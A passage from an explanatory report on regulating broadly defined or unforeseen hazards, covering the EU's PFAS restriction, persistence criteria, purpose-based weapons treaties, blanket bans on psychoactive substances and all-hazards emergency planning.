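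The proposal has moved slowly because it is so broad. The countries registered their intention in July 2021. The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) received more than 5,600 comments in the first consultation, according to *European Chemical Agency supports EU-wide restriction on 'forever chemicals'*, an article by the campaign group Environmental Investigation Agency. ECHA's risk committee adopted its opinion in March 2026, and its socio-economic committee followed on 19 November, as Blue Frog Scientific's *Universal PFAS Restriction* reports.

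Both committees want a broad restriction, but they disagree about exceptions. The law firm Linklaters' analysis of their positions in the spring, *EU universal PFAS restriction process enters its decisive phase*, explains that the risk committee favoured a full ban on scientific grounds, while the socio-economic committee preferred a ban with exceptions for particular uses. If the EU grants exceptions, the risk committee wants companies to have plans for limiting emissions at each site and to report what they release, according to CMS's *Support for EU-wide PFAS restriction with targeted derogations*.

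The restriction was not yet law in early December 2026. The European Commission has to draft it, member states have to consider the draft, and the European Parliament and Council can then object. Boursorama's *Polluants éternels* (2026) reports that the legislation is due in early 2027.

The broad proposal seems to have displaced narrower ones. The European Court of Auditors found that nobody has begun a new procedure to restrict any PFAS at EU level since the five countries submitted the broad proposal. Some member states have passed their own bans instead of waiting. A group-wide rule can save a great deal of time once it exists, but until then Europeans may have fewer new protections than a series of small restrictions would have given them.

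The problem extends beyond PFAS. In 2022, the EU published a plan to restrict whole groups of chemicals, including flame retardants and bisphenols. Nearly two-thirds of the plan's 22 files are "effectively frozen", according to a review by two campaign groups in EEB's *Europe's bold chemical safety drive is on ice*.

### Whether persistence alone is enough

Some scientists would simplify the criteria much further. In 2019, Ian Cousins and colleagues argued that governments should regulate highly persistent chemicals even if they don't accumulate in animals and have no known toxic effects. If people keep releasing such a chemical, its concentration keeps rising and may eventually cross the threshold for some effect, perhaps one that nobody has thought to test for. That effect couldn't be reversed quickly, because the chemical stays in the environment long after the releases stop.

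A simple model shows how strongly persistence affects the amount that builds up. If factories release *E* tonnes a year of a chemical with a half-life of *h* years, the amount in the environment after *t* years is

*E* × *h* ÷ ln 2 × (1 − 2^(−*t*/*h*)).

With releases of 100 tonnes a year that stop after 50 years, the results are:

| Half-life | Tonnes present after 10 years | After 50 years | 10 years after releases stop |
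|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 24 | 24 | Almost none |
| 10 years | 721 | 1,398 | 699 |
| 100 years | 966 | 4,226 | 3,943 |

The amount of the chemical with a half-life of two months stops increasing almost at once, and if the chemical proves harmful, a ban solves the problem within a year or so. The amount of the chemical with a half-life of 100 years is still increasing after five decades, and 93% of it remains ten years after a complete ban. Regulators who wait for proof of harm can therefore correct their mistake with the short-lived chemical but not with the long-lived one.

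Chemical companies object that a chemical's properties don't create a risk unless someone is exposed to it. They note that sand and glass are extremely persistent, and nobody wants to ban them. Manufacturers of fluoropolymers, the PFAS plastics in non-stick pans and some medical implants, also argue that the molecules are too large to enter cells. The industry would prefer officials to estimate how much of a substance reaches people and compare that with a harmful dose. United States law is closer to this approach, since regulators generally have to find an "unreasonable risk" before they can restrict a chemical already on the market.

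When people release a chemical that hardly degrades, however, low exposure today doesn't mean low exposure in the future, as the bottom row of the table shows. Exposure estimates also cover only the routes that someone has thought of, and PFOS was in polar bears' blood before regulators thought to look for it there. EU officials therefore don't try to calculate a safe level for PBT and vPvB chemicals, and instead treat the amount released as a stand-in for the risk. Critics of fluoropolymers add that the finished plastic is only part of the problem, because factories have released PFOA and GenX while making it.

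The objection is much stronger for uses that release very little and have no good substitute, such as some medical devices. Banning those uses could cause deaths while preventing only a little pollution. Testing for persistence alone would also catch most harmful persistent chemicals but flag many harmless ones. Persistence would be a reasonable trigger for limiting releases or requiring companies to justify each use, but a poor one for automatic bans.

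Rules that require several properties together can also misclassify chemicals. The silicone ingredient D4 lasts in sediment, accumulates in fish and travels through the air, so it can look like a global pollutant. But most airborne D4 breaks down in the atmosphere rather than settling in remote regions, so these properties don't combine to expose the animals there. Some environmental chemists consider D4 a false positive and want officials to rely more on models of where a chemical ends up.

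### New members and new kinds of harm

Most of the chemicals added under the Stockholm tests resemble those the treaty first listed. All 12 original POPs contain chlorine, and 24 of the 25 additions contain chlorine or the related elements bromine or fluorine. The exception is UV-328, which countries listed in 2023 after the committee had debated whether it could travel long distances inside floating plastic and seabirds.

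The criteria were harder to apply to PFOS, which accumulates by a different mechanism from the original 12 chemicals. Its accumulation in fish fell below the numerical threshold, but the committee could use evidence from mammals and birds. The treaty was able to cover this unfamiliar type of POP only because the criteria left room for judgement and researchers had already found the chemical in wildlife.

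Even a close relative of a listed chemical can be hard to list. Dioxins that contain chlorine have been on the list since 2001. In 2025, the committee considered dioxins that contain bromine, or both bromine and chlorine. These act on the same receptor in the body, but up to 4,200 variants are possible, and scientists have tested only some of them. For many variants, the draft therefore relied on the properties of similar chemicals. IISD reports that most members who spoke wanted to proceed, but three were not convinced by the evidence on transport and harm, and the committee postponed its decision. A revised draft was on the agenda for September 2026, according to the Stockholm Convention's *Twenty-second meeting of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee (POPRC.22)*.

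Such tests can miss dangers like the damage chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) do to the ozone layer. Chemists developed CFCs around 1930 as safe replacements for the toxic or flammable gases then used in refrigerators. CFCs are barely toxic at ordinary concentrations and don't build up in animals. CFC-12, a common one, has a log Kow of about 2.2, which means it dissolves only about 150 times more readily in octanol than in water. It lasts about a century in the atmosphere, so it would easily have met Annex D's tests for persistence and transport, but it would not have met the test for accumulation. No laboratory test of toxicity would have revealed the danger, because the damage occurs high in the atmosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks CFCs apart and the chlorine they release destroys ozone. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked this out in 1974, more than 40 years after companies began selling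 CFCs.

A rule based on persistence alone might have given officials a reason to limit CFCs before anyone understood how they destroy ozone. But the rule would have had to cover persistence in air, and the EU's thresholds cover only water, sediment and soil. Once scientists understood the mechanism, they could measure how much ozone each gas destroys, and EU law now has a separate hazard class for damage to the ozone layer. Countries agreed to phase out CFCs under a different law, the Montreal Protocol of 1987, a treaty that lists the gases it controls.

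Companies replaced CFCs with gases that do less or no damage to the ozone layer, but many of these were powerful greenhouse gases. Companies are now replacing those with newer gases, including a refrigerant for car air conditioning that breaks down within about two weeks. It turns almost entirely into trifluoroacetic acid, a very persistent PFAS that rain carries into rivers and groundwater. Annex D calls for data on breakdown products "where relevant", but trifluoroacetic acid hardly accumulates in fish, so, like PFOS and PFHxS, it would fall short of the numerical threshold for bioaccumulation.

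## Bans defined by purpose or effect

The Stockholm tests can be applied to any chemical, but companies may keep selling it until countries list it. Some laws reverse this default by banning everything that fits a broad description and then naming the exceptions, so a new substance that fits is illegal from the day someone makes it. Two weapons treaties define what they ban mainly by its purpose, while British and Irish drug laws define it mainly by its effect.

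### Weapons defined by purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997 and has 193 member states. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons implements it. Article II treats every toxic chemical, and the ingredients for making one, as a weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion. The Convention defines a toxic chemical as one that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes, whatever its origin.

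The treaty permits four kinds of purpose:

- peaceful ones, such as industry, farming, research and medicine
- protection against chemical weapons
- military uses that don't depend on toxicity
- law enforcement, including riot control

OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* points out that the Chemical Weapons Convention never defines "chemical weapons purposes". Any purpose outside the four permitted kinds is illegal, so the drafters didn't have to imagine every way of using poison as a weapon.

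A government could easily lie about its purpose, so the treaty also requires the type and quantity of the chemical to be consistent with the permitted purpose. If a government said it kept a very toxic chemical for testing gas masks, a few grams would be plausible, but a stock of ten tonnes would count as a weapon even if nobody could prove what the government planned to do with it.

The criterion also covers ordinary chemicals. Water companies use chlorine as a disinfectant, and it isn't on any of the treaty's lists, but it becomes a chemical weapon when someone releases it to kill people. The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?* explains this in connection with the April 2018 attack on Douma, Syria, and adds that the criterion is meant to cover future chemicals too.

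The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has an older version of the rule in the Chemical Weapons Convention. It bars countries from developing, producing, acquiring or keeping microbes, other biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. The treaty names no diseases, so it covers even an engineered virus that nobody had thought of in 1975. Both treaties cover toxins, the poisons that living things produce.

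### Why inspectors still need lists

The criterion determines what is illegal, but inspectors can't use it to decide which chemical plants to visit. They can't tell what a chemical is intended for by examining it, and companies can't declare every chemical that could hurt someone, since even household products such as bleach would count.

The Chemical Weapons Convention therefore has three lists of chemicals, called schedules. Countries chose the chemicals for their toxicity, their history in warfare and their commercial usefulness, according to *Fundamental Provisions*, from India's National Authority for the convention. Plants that handle listed chemicals are subject to verification, as are some that make unlisted organic chemicals. Members can also request a surprise inspection of any suspicious site, but none did so in the treaty's first 25 years.

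Routine inspection also depends on what governments declare. The OPCW confirmed the destruction of 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents that Syria had declared. Yet in August 2026 its teams verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs that Bashar al-Assad's government had never declared (Asharq Al-Awsat, *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons*, 2026). Such work needs money as well as legal authority, and *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026) reports that the United States has stopped funding efforts to find and destroy chemical weapons.

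The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme. The treaty made the programme illegal but gave other countries no means of finding it.

### The poisoning in Salisbury

On 4 March 2018, in the English city of Salisbury, someone used a nerve agent from the Novichok group to try to kill Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy who had worked for Britain. Skripal survived, but a woman in nearby Amesbury died that summer after coming into contact with the same poison. The OPCW's laboratories confirmed that Britain had identified the poison correctly.

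The Soviet Union developed these agents before the treaty came into force, according to the Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*, and a Russian chemist revealed the programme in 1992. The agents were not on the treaty's lists in 2018, but the general purpose criterion banned them, so nobody had to change the law before calling the attack a violation.

Member states added Novichok agents and another group of nerve agents to the strictest list on 27 November 2019, nearly 21 months after the attack. They adopted two proposals by consensus, one from Canada, the Netherlands and the United States and the other from Russia. OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General in Response to the Adoption of Two Decisions* (2019) explains that countries didn't have to ratify the changes, which would take effect automatically 180 days after formal notification. They took effect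 on 7 June 2020.

The poison used in the UK attack was already illegal before it was added to Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention, though Business Recorder's *Watchdog bans UK attack poison in historic first* described the addition as a ban. Costanzi Research's *CWC Schedule 1 Amendment* explains that the change made the agents subject to declaration and verification. Even these requirements might not have prevented the attack, since a government that keeps a poison for assassinations is unlikely to declare it.

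The new entries cover families of related chemicals as well as specific ones, but they left gaps. In August 2020, less than three months after the entries took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent that resembled the newly listed ones but wasn't on the list. He survived but died in a Russian prison in February 2024. Two years later, five European governments announced that their laboratories had found epibatidine, a toxin from South American frogs, in samples from his body. *Joint statement by The UK, Sweden, France, Germany, and The Netherlands* (Government of Sweden, 2026) concluded that poisoning was "highly likely" to have caused his death.

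The treaty lists only two toxins by name, ricin and saxitoxin, but the criterion also covers epibatidine, so the legal argument could focus on what had happened. The Czech Republic (2026) backed a request for clarification under the treaty, while Russia rejected the accusation, according to Kyiv Post's *‘Absurd Insinuations’*. In all three poisonings, the open-ended ban already covered the substance, but investigators identified it only after someone had used it.

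### Britain's ban on psychoactive substances

Drug laws provide better data than chemical weapons bans, because people sell and use drugs far more often than they use chemical weapons. Britain's Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 bans listed substances and groups of substances. In the 2000s, shops began to sell "legal highs", new drugs that imitated banned ones. Whenever the government banned one, chemists could alter the molecule slightly and sell the result. By 2018 the Act covered more than 500 new psychoactive substances, according to the Home Office (2018), Britain's interior ministry.

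The Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 was meant to end this pursuit. It covers any substance that can affect a person's "mental functioning or emotional state" by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system. Parliament exempted alcohol, nicotine, caffeine, food, medicines and drugs already controlled under the 1971 Act. Making, importing or supplying any other such substance for people to consume carries up to seven years in prison. Possession for personal use is legal except in prisons and other places of custody.

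Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018) compared the situation before and after the law took effect in May 2016:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| UK-run websites openly selling the drugs | 104 | 3 |
| Users aged 16–59, England and Wales | 244,000 (0.7%) | 121,000 (0.4%) |
| Share of people aged 16–24 using them, England and Wales | 2.6% | 1.2% |
| Adults in treatment for them in prisons and other secure settings, England | 3,609 | 4,816 |
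| Deaths in a year, England and Wales | 42 | 30 |
| Deaths in a year, Scotland | 125 | 304 |
| Substances new to the UK found in a year | 8 | 8 |

The law succeeded most clearly against open sales. Within about six months, 31 shops had closed and another 332 retailers had stopped selling the drugs. Many had done so before the law took effect, some after pressure from police and local officials.

The fall in use probably had more to do with supply than with respect for the law. Among people who also used other illegal drugs, the share who had used a new substance fell from 7.7% in the year before the ban to 3.5% two years later. Among people who used no other illegal drug, it stayed at 0.1%. Users also reported higher prices and more difficulty finding the drugs. But the survey covered only households, so it missed prisoners and most homeless people, and use in prisons continued or grew.

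The figures on deaths are harder to interpret. The fall in England and Wales is small enough to be chance. In Scotland, 259 of the 304 deaths involved etizolam, a sedative, and most of the people who died had also taken other drugs, such as heroin. *Deaths from Novel Psychoactive Substances in England, Wales and Northern Ireland*, by Deen, Claridge and colleagues, compares the three years before the ban with the three years after it. Deaths in which laboratories had detected a new substance rose from 91 to 202, while other drug deaths reported to the same database rose by 8%. Better laboratory tests may explain part of the increase. By contrast, The Week's *What are legal highs and has the government ban worked?* cites official statistics in which deaths fell from 123 in 2016 to 61 in 2017, but those figures include drugs that Britain had banned years earlier.

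None of these counts shows how many people would have died without the law. The law applied to the whole country at once, so researchers had no comparison group. The government also moved many of the most harmful substances to the 1971 Act soon afterwards.

New drugs also kept appearing. The Home Office suggests that chemists still had a reason to invent them, because the penalties under the 1971 Act are harsher and other countries still ban drugs by name. But a Welsh testing service found 73 different new substances in the year after the ban, down from 128 the year before. The review concluded that the government had achieved most of its main aims but had not ended the "cat and mouse" game. Transform's *Psychoactive substances act* (2018), a response from a drug reform campaign group, called the same review an admission of "extensive failure".

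### Ireland's two laws

Ireland passed the world's first blanket ban on new psychoactive substances in 2010, according to Windle and Murphy's *How a Moral Panic Influenced the World’s First Blanket Ban*. It had tried banning listed substances a few months earlier, so the two approaches can be compared directly. Trinity College Dublin's *Study Shows Significant Fall in Use of ‘Headshop’ Drugs among Young People* reports that in May 2010, when the country had 102 shops selling these drugs, the government banned more than 100 substances by name. About half the shops closed, but many of the others switched to unlisted substances. In August, the government made it a crime to sell any psychoactive substance for human consumption unless another law already regulated it. By the end of the year nearly all the shops had closed, according to a government statement in the records of Ireland's parliament,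 the Oireachtas (2016).

Treatment for problems with the new drugs fell by nearly 50% within two years, according to *Psychoactive substances* (2017), a summary from Ireland's Health Research Board. The psychiatrist Bobby Smyth reports in *Head shops and new psychoactive substances* that harm to health began to decline within months of the closures. These results are more encouraging than Britain's, but the two Irish laws came so close together that researchers can't separate their effects on health. The shops' reaction to the first law is stronger evidence, because sellers exploited a gap that the second law then closed.

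### Vague terms and difficult proof

People need to know in advance what is illegal, and a broad definition can make that unclear. Critics of the British law said it could cover flowers, perfume and church incense, since these can affect mood. The government's answer was the list of exemptions and the requirement that the substance be for human consumption. By 2018, the Home Office had found no evidence of harm to exempt trades or activities, and it had not needed to change the list.

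Dentists use nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, as an anaesthetic, so people accused of selling it for parties argued that it was an exempt medicine. In *R v Chapman*, the Court of Appeal decided that judges must examine each product and its intended use, and that canisters not made for medical purposes and supplied purely for recreation were not medicines. In *R v Rochester*, the court confirmed that the gas was psychoactive. That ruling also cast doubt on the status of "poppers", inhaled drugs that the government had considered legal because they affect the brain only indirectly.

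Proof can also be difficult when nobody has studied a new drug in people. British prosecutors rely on laboratory tests of how the drug acts on cells, and Crown Courts accepted such evidence for synthetic drugs that imitate cannabis. Britain had brought about 270 prosecutions by early 2018. Smyth believed Ireland had brought only one or two, but he argues in Irish Legal News' *Controversial ban on new psychoactive substances succeeds in reducing health problems* that Ireland's law worked because shopkeepers didn't want to risk a trial.

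That kind of deterrence has less effect on people who already break the law. After the British ban, street dealers became the main source of synthetic cannabis, and some websites moved abroad. In the study by Deen and colleagues, the share of deaths among people living in the most deprived areas rose from 50% to 66%. The law seems to have protected casual users better than people who were homeless or already dependent on drugs.

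Britain has also continued to list drugs. Deen and colleagues see the two laws as complementary, with the broad ban restricting a new drug while experts gather the evidence for stricter control. But the combination can be awkward. In 2016 a minister refused to put etizolam under a temporary order, partly because the order would have made it legal to possess the drug in prison. The government listed etizolam permanently six months later. It listed nitrous oxide in 2023, after the broad ban had made no measurable difference to how many people used it.

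The weapons treaties have vague terms too. In 2002, Russian forces used an incapacitating gas to end a siege in a Moscow theatre, and more than 100 hostages died. Governments disagreed for years about whether the Chemical Weapons Convention's exception for "law enforcement" covered such chemicals. In 2021, a majority of the member states that voted decided that it does not cover their use in aerosol form. National courts can settle such a dispute with a binding judgment, but the treaty has no equivalent court, so countries have to negotiate.

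### From drugs to catastrophes

The drug laws are good evidence that legislators can write a workable ban on things that don't exist yet, and that legitimate businesses will mostly obey it. But the new drugs belonged to a known class. Officials already knew which effect they wanted to prevent, and laboratories could test for it. Nobody has a comparable test for whether a new technology could cause a global catastrophe.

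Banning too much also did unusually little harm, because few people needed the unnamed drugs in British shops for anything except intoxication. By contrast, a blanket ban on technologies that copy themselves would cover vaccines made from live viruses and a great deal of ordinary software. The list of exemptions would have to be much longer, and a mistake in it could do much more harm.

A ban based on purpose partly avoids that drawback, but it doesn't prevent accidents. The Biological Weapons Convention allows scientists to study a dangerous virus for peaceful reasons, and the virus will be just as contagious if it escapes. Such a ban would also have allowed CFCs, which companies made for refrigerators.

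Partial compliance is also much less reassuring when a single failure could be catastrophic. Suppose that 100 laboratories do dangerous research. Ninety-five are careful, each with a 0.01% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, and five are reckless, each with a 1% chance. The expected number of disasters is

95 × 0.0001 + 5 × 0.01 = 0.0595 a year.

If a ban stops all the careful laboratories and none of the reckless ones, it closes 95% of the laboratories but removes only 16% of the risk. These numbers are invented, but British drug sales changed in a similar way when the shops closed and the street dealers carried on. To reduce the remaining 84% of the risk, a government would have to find the five reckless laboratories, which it can't do with a broad definition alone.

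## Emergency planning for all hazards

Laws cannot prevent every disaster, so governments also have to prepare for the ones that happen. All-hazards planners expect most disasters to require the same tasks, whatever the cause. If they are right, a government can prepare for an unidentified hazard without guessing how it will behave.

### Why different disasters create similar work

The theory grew out of field research in the United States. In 1963 the sociologist E. L. Quarantelli co-founded the Disaster Research Center, then at Ohio State University. The center sent researchers to earthquakes, floods, explosions and other disasters soon after they struck. The researchers found that victims rarely panicked and often rescued one another before officials arrived. Many of the worst problems arose among the organisations that came to help, which couldn't contact one another, duplicated work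 or disagreed about who was in charge.

Disaster researchers separated the needs that a disaster creates from those that the response creates. An earthquake creates a need for search and rescue, care of the injured and repairs to the water supply. The rescue effort then creates a need for communication, reliable information about the damage, and agreement on who decides what. The needs created by the response hardly depend on what caused the disaster.

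Quarantelli later argued that planning should focus mostly on "agent-generic" tasks, which arise in most disasters whatever their cause, or "agent". Agent-specific tasks, such as washing a toxic chemical off survivors, arise only in some. He recognized that disasters differ, but thought that differences such as the amount of warning don't follow the usual categories of disaster, since a flash flood and a chemical explosion can both leave people only minutes to react. A plan built on his advice has a long general part and short annexes for particular hazards.

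Even generic tasks can require very different actions:

| Task | Hurricane | Toxic gas leak | Pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn people | Days ahead | Minutes ahead, if at all | Over weeks, with changing advice |
| Move people to safety | Evacuate them, often to crowded shelters | Keep them indoors or evacuate them | Keep them apart |
| Treat patients | Injuries, mostly within days | Poisoning and contamination | Infectious patients, for months or years |
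| Get outside help | From unaffected regions | From nearby towns | Limited, since most regions need help at once |

The first two columns support Quarantelli, because a town that can evacuate people from one of these hazards can probably do so from the other. The pandemic column supports his view much less, because a crowded shelter that protects people from a hurricane also helps a virus spread, and a county can't borrow nurses if its neighbours have none to spare. The lack of outside help would be worse in a global catastrophe, when every region might be affected.

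### From scenario to plan

Emergency planners usually start with scenarios. Before COVID-19, British officials wrote a "reasonable worst-case scenario", a severe but plausible version of events, for each major risk. They looked for consequences that several scenarios shared, such as mass casualties or a loss of power, and estimated how large these could become. They could then work out what capabilities the country needed and test them in exercises.

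Britain's 2011 influenza strategy illustrates the arithmetic. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, officials assumed that up to half the population would fall ill and that 2.5% of those people would die without effective treatment. In a population of 67 million, that is

67,000,000 × 0.50 × 0.025 = 837,500 deaths.

The strategy called for local services to be able to cope with as many as 315,000 extra deaths in 15 weeks, perhaps half of them within three weeks. That would be about 7,500 deaths a day at the peak. Planners can use this figure to work out how much mortuary and burial capacity they need, and that capacity would also be useful after many other disasters.

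But the same strategy would not have led anyone to plan a large contact-tracing service, because it was based on the assumption that the virus couldn't be stopped from spreading. The choice of scenario therefore affects even supposedly general capabilities. Officials also left the least likely scenarios out of their risk assessments. In 2019 the cutoff was a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening over the next one to two years. A hazard nobody had thought of had no scenario either, so the country was prepared for it only if its consequences happened to resemble those of a hazard on the list.

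### From civil defence to FEMA

American emergency planners at first planned only for a Soviet attack. Congress passed the Federal Civil Defense Act in 1950, and officials spent the following years organising sirens, shelters and volunteers for a nuclear war. Local governments had far more experience of floods and storms and wanted to use the same people and equipment for those. In the 1970s, the federal government formally accepted this "dual use".

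By the late 1970s, more than 100 federal agencies had some role in handling disasters. State governors complained that they didn't know whom to call, and President Jimmy Carter merged many of the programmes into the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) in 1979.

FEMA had a general mandate, but in the 1980s it devoted much of its effort to preparing for nuclear war, including secret plans to keep the government working after an attack. Its slow response to Hurricane Andrew in 1992 led some politicians to call for its abolition. James Lee Witt, who had managed emergencies for Arkansas, took over in 1993 and turned the agency towards natural disasters. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the government moved FEMA into the new Department of Homeland Security, whose main purpose was to prevent terrorism.

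### Hurricane Katrina

Katrina struck the Gulf Coast on 29 August 2005. Floodwalls and levees failed, about 80% of New Orleans flooded, and thousands of people waited for days without enough food, water or medical care. Critics blamed the new emphasis on terrorism, and they had some good evidence. Twelve of the 15 national scenarios that federal officials used for planning were attacks. In July, government auditors had reported that almost three-quarters of the Department of Homeland Security's grant money for emergency workers went to programmes explicitly focused on terrorism. Also in July, the department's head, Michael Chertoff, had announced that FEMA would lose its remaining responsibility for preparedness.

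However, FEMA had also performed badly after Hurricane Hugo in 1989 and Hurricane Andrew, long before terrorism dominated its work. Officials had also anticipated a storm like Katrina. In July 2004, federal, state and local officials worked through a fictional storm called Hurricane Pam, which flooded New Orleans and killed more than 60,000 people. They knew that many residents had no car. When Katrina came, they still hadn't finished the plans that were supposed to follow from the exercise.

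The Coast Guard had joined the same department in 2003, yet it rescued more than 33,000 people after Katrina. Its crews were used to acting on their own judgement when they couldn't reach their commanders, and it had moved aircraft and boats out of the storm's path so that they could return quickly. Joining a department focused on terrorism was therefore not enough to ruin an agency's response to a hurricane.

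The emphasis on terrorism most likely weakened a system that already had serious faults. Much of what went wrong, including problems with communication and transport and disputes over authority, could have happened in any kind of disaster. That supports Quarantelli's view of what matters in a disaster, but it also shows that a government can call its plan "all-hazards" without being able to carry out the most common tasks. In 2006, Congress returned most preparedness work to FEMA and required the agency's head to have emergency management experience.

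### Britain's single pandemic scenario

COVID-19 was a harder test because it was a new disease. Britain had a general legal framework for emergencies and assessed many kinds of risk. But the UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that its planning for pandemics relied on influenza alone. Officials did have a scenario for other new infectious diseases, which they based on the 2003 SARS outbreak, but they expected such a disease to remain small:

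| Year of assessment | Deaths from pandemic influenza | Deaths from another emerging disease |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 200 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 101 to 1,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 200 |

By June 2023, Britain had recorded more than 225,000 deaths involving COVID-19. The disease spread as in the first scenario, but officials had planned to use the most relevant measures, such as tracing and isolating contacts, only in the second. The health service routinely used these measures for rare, dangerous infections, but nobody had prepared to use them nationally.

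Officials believed a country "ready for flu" would be "ready for anything", and the influenza strategy itself mentioned SARS as a disease they could adapt it to. The government's risk assessments repeatedly referred to a national contingency plan for SARS. When the inquiry asked for this plan, the government couldn't produce it, and the inquiry doubts it ever existed.

Matt Hancock, the health secretary when the pandemic began, told the inquiry that planning for influenza was a smaller mistake than failing to plan to stop the disease. He had an interest in blaming a strategy he had inherited, and the inquiry holds him partly responsible for not correcting it. But he has a point, because officials planning to suppress an influenza pandemic would have needed more testing, border checks and support for people in isolation, most of which would have been useful against a coronavirus. A plan for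 one hazard can be adapted to others if it includes several ways of dealing with that hazard.

Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's emergency planning secretariat from 2016 to 2020, argued that her office didn't have the capacity to plan for many pandemic scenarios. This is a reasonable worry, since planners can always add another scenario. But a large coronavirus outbreak was a plausible scenario after SARS and MERS, a related disease that caused a major outbreak in South Korean hospitals in 2015. Planning for a few more scenarios would also have cost very little compared with the £376 billion or more that the inquiry expects the pandemic to cost the government.

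The inquiry recommended that officials assess a range of scenarios for each risk and consider how to prevent an emergency as well as how to cope with it. It advised them to give less weight to likelihood, because likelihood is hard to estimate and unlikely events can be disastrous. It also recommended a new strategy for emergencies that affect the whole of society. Officials would reassess this strategy and hold a national pandemic exercise at least every three years. Outsiders known as "red teams" would challenge the government's assumptions.

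The inquiry also moved some way towards planning by characteristics. It thinks preparations should focus on how easily a pathogen spreads and adapts, whether people can pass it on before they have symptoms, and what proportion of infected people it kills. Planners would combine these properties into scenarios of varying severity and work out in advance which measures would be proportionate to each. This would help with a new threat of a known kind, but for other kinds of disaster the government would still depend on its general capabilities.

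### New Zealand's adaptable influenza plan

New Zealand adopted an "all hazards, all risks" approach in 2001, covering dangers as different as espionage, transport accidents and pandemics, according to *Part 2* of the Office of the Auditor-General's review of the COVID-19 response. But the country's pandemic plan, like Britain's, was written for influenza.

Unlike the other plan, New Zealand's had separate stages for keeping a disease out of the country and for eliminating the first clusters, before a stage for managing widespread illness. As an island nation with few points of entry, New Zealand had more reason to think these early stages could succeed. When COVID-19 arrived, its officials at least had a plan that treated stopping the disease as possible.

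New Zealand's influenza plan was inadequate for Covid-19. The Spinoff's *Covid-19 Royal Commission releases first report* (2024) summarises the official inquiry, which found that the country was better prepared than many and that the plan was useful at first, but that it was not designed to adapt to a different disease or a long emergency. The government chose to eliminate the virus and had no alternative ready for when elimination was no longer possible. Its civil defence system was built for short, regional emergencies such as earthquakes and floods. The Office of the Auditor-General had also found that agencies weren't properly held to account for planning and that many people didn't understand the emergency arrangements.

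In *Covid inquiry report is excellent guide to preparing for next pandemic*, the public health researchers Baker, Kvalsvig and colleagues (2024) stress the Royal Commission's conclusion that New Zealand was not well prepared for a pandemic of Covid's scale and duration. Earthquakes and floods have different causes, but officials had learned from both to expect a short crisis. A system can therefore nominally cover every hazard and still assume that every emergency will be short.

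*Whītiki Aotearoa* (Royal Commission of Inquiry into COVID-19 Lessons Learned, 2024) recommended that future governments look after all aspects of people's lives in a pandemic, including education, income and mental health. It also recommended that one central part of government coordinate preparations, and that a pandemic plan cover every ministry and a range of scenarios. By September 2025, the McGuinness Institute (2025), a New Zealand think tank, was concerned about how slowly the government was carrying out such recommendations.

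The second phase of the Royal Commission of Inquiry into COVID-19 Lessons Learned (2026) dealt mainly with later decisions, including vaccine mandates and the lockdowns of late 2021. Its lessons begin with the systems governments need to make good decisions. David Murdoch of the University of Otago highlights its advice to plan early for the social effects of a pandemic, rather than leaving them until the recovery.

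### Whether general planning improves outcomes

Nobody appears to have compared the results of general and hazard-specific planning in otherwise similar places. Such a study would be difficult because major disasters are rare in any one town, almost every modern plan combines the two approaches, and places that plan well tend to be richer and better governed. Cross-country comparisons of COVID-19 deaths have similar problems.

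The Disaster Research Center's case studies are good evidence that coordination problems recur, since its researchers saw them in hundreds of events. But the studies had no comparison group, so they can't show how many lives a general plan would have saved. Most of the disasters were also local and short, so we can learn little from them about a pandemic or harvest failures on several continents.

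In 2009, the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared federal disaster spending, damage and presidential election results across American counties over time. They estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage. They also found that voters rewarded presidents for relief spending but not for preparedness, which may help explain why governments underinvest in it. The study is more relevant to whether governments should prepare at all than to whether they should plan for all hazards together, because it didn't separate general plans from measures such as flood defences. Counties that received preparedness money may also have differed from the others in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

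Research on exercises is weaker still. Researchers mostly ask participants whether they feel more confident or better informed afterwards, and sometimes test what they have learned. They seldom study how the same organisations perform in a real disaster. This matters because participants in the Hurricane Pam exercise correctly identified many problems that they later failed to solve.

### The case for planning by hazard

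Some of the clearest successes in disaster planning come from measures that work against only one or two hazards. In 1970, a cyclone killed at least 300,000 people in what is now Bangladesh. The country later built cyclone shelters and embankments and trained tens of thousands of volunteers to spread warnings. Cyclone Sidr, another very powerful storm, killed about 3,400 people there in 2007. The storms were not identical, and the country had become richer, but few people doubt that the shelters and warnings saved many lives.

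The same is true of damage to buildings. In 2019, the US National Institute of Building Sciences estimated that federal grants for reducing disaster damage had saved about $6 for every dollar spent, including $7 for river floods and $3 for earthquakes. These estimates come from engineering models rather than comparisons of towns with and without grants, but they show how much the best use of money can depend on the hazard. So someone who wants to save the most lives from known dangers should often start with the hazard.

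All-hazards planning also does little to prevent a disaster, since a good evacuation plan doesn't stop a reactor from melting down.

But for unforeseen hazards, general preparations are more useful than specific ones. Nobody can build the equivalent of a cyclone shelter for a hazard they don't know about, whereas reliable communications and stores of food may well help. Sepasspour's proposal for joint policies on global catastrophes applies this reasoning on a larger scale.

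### The American turn to "risk-informed" planning

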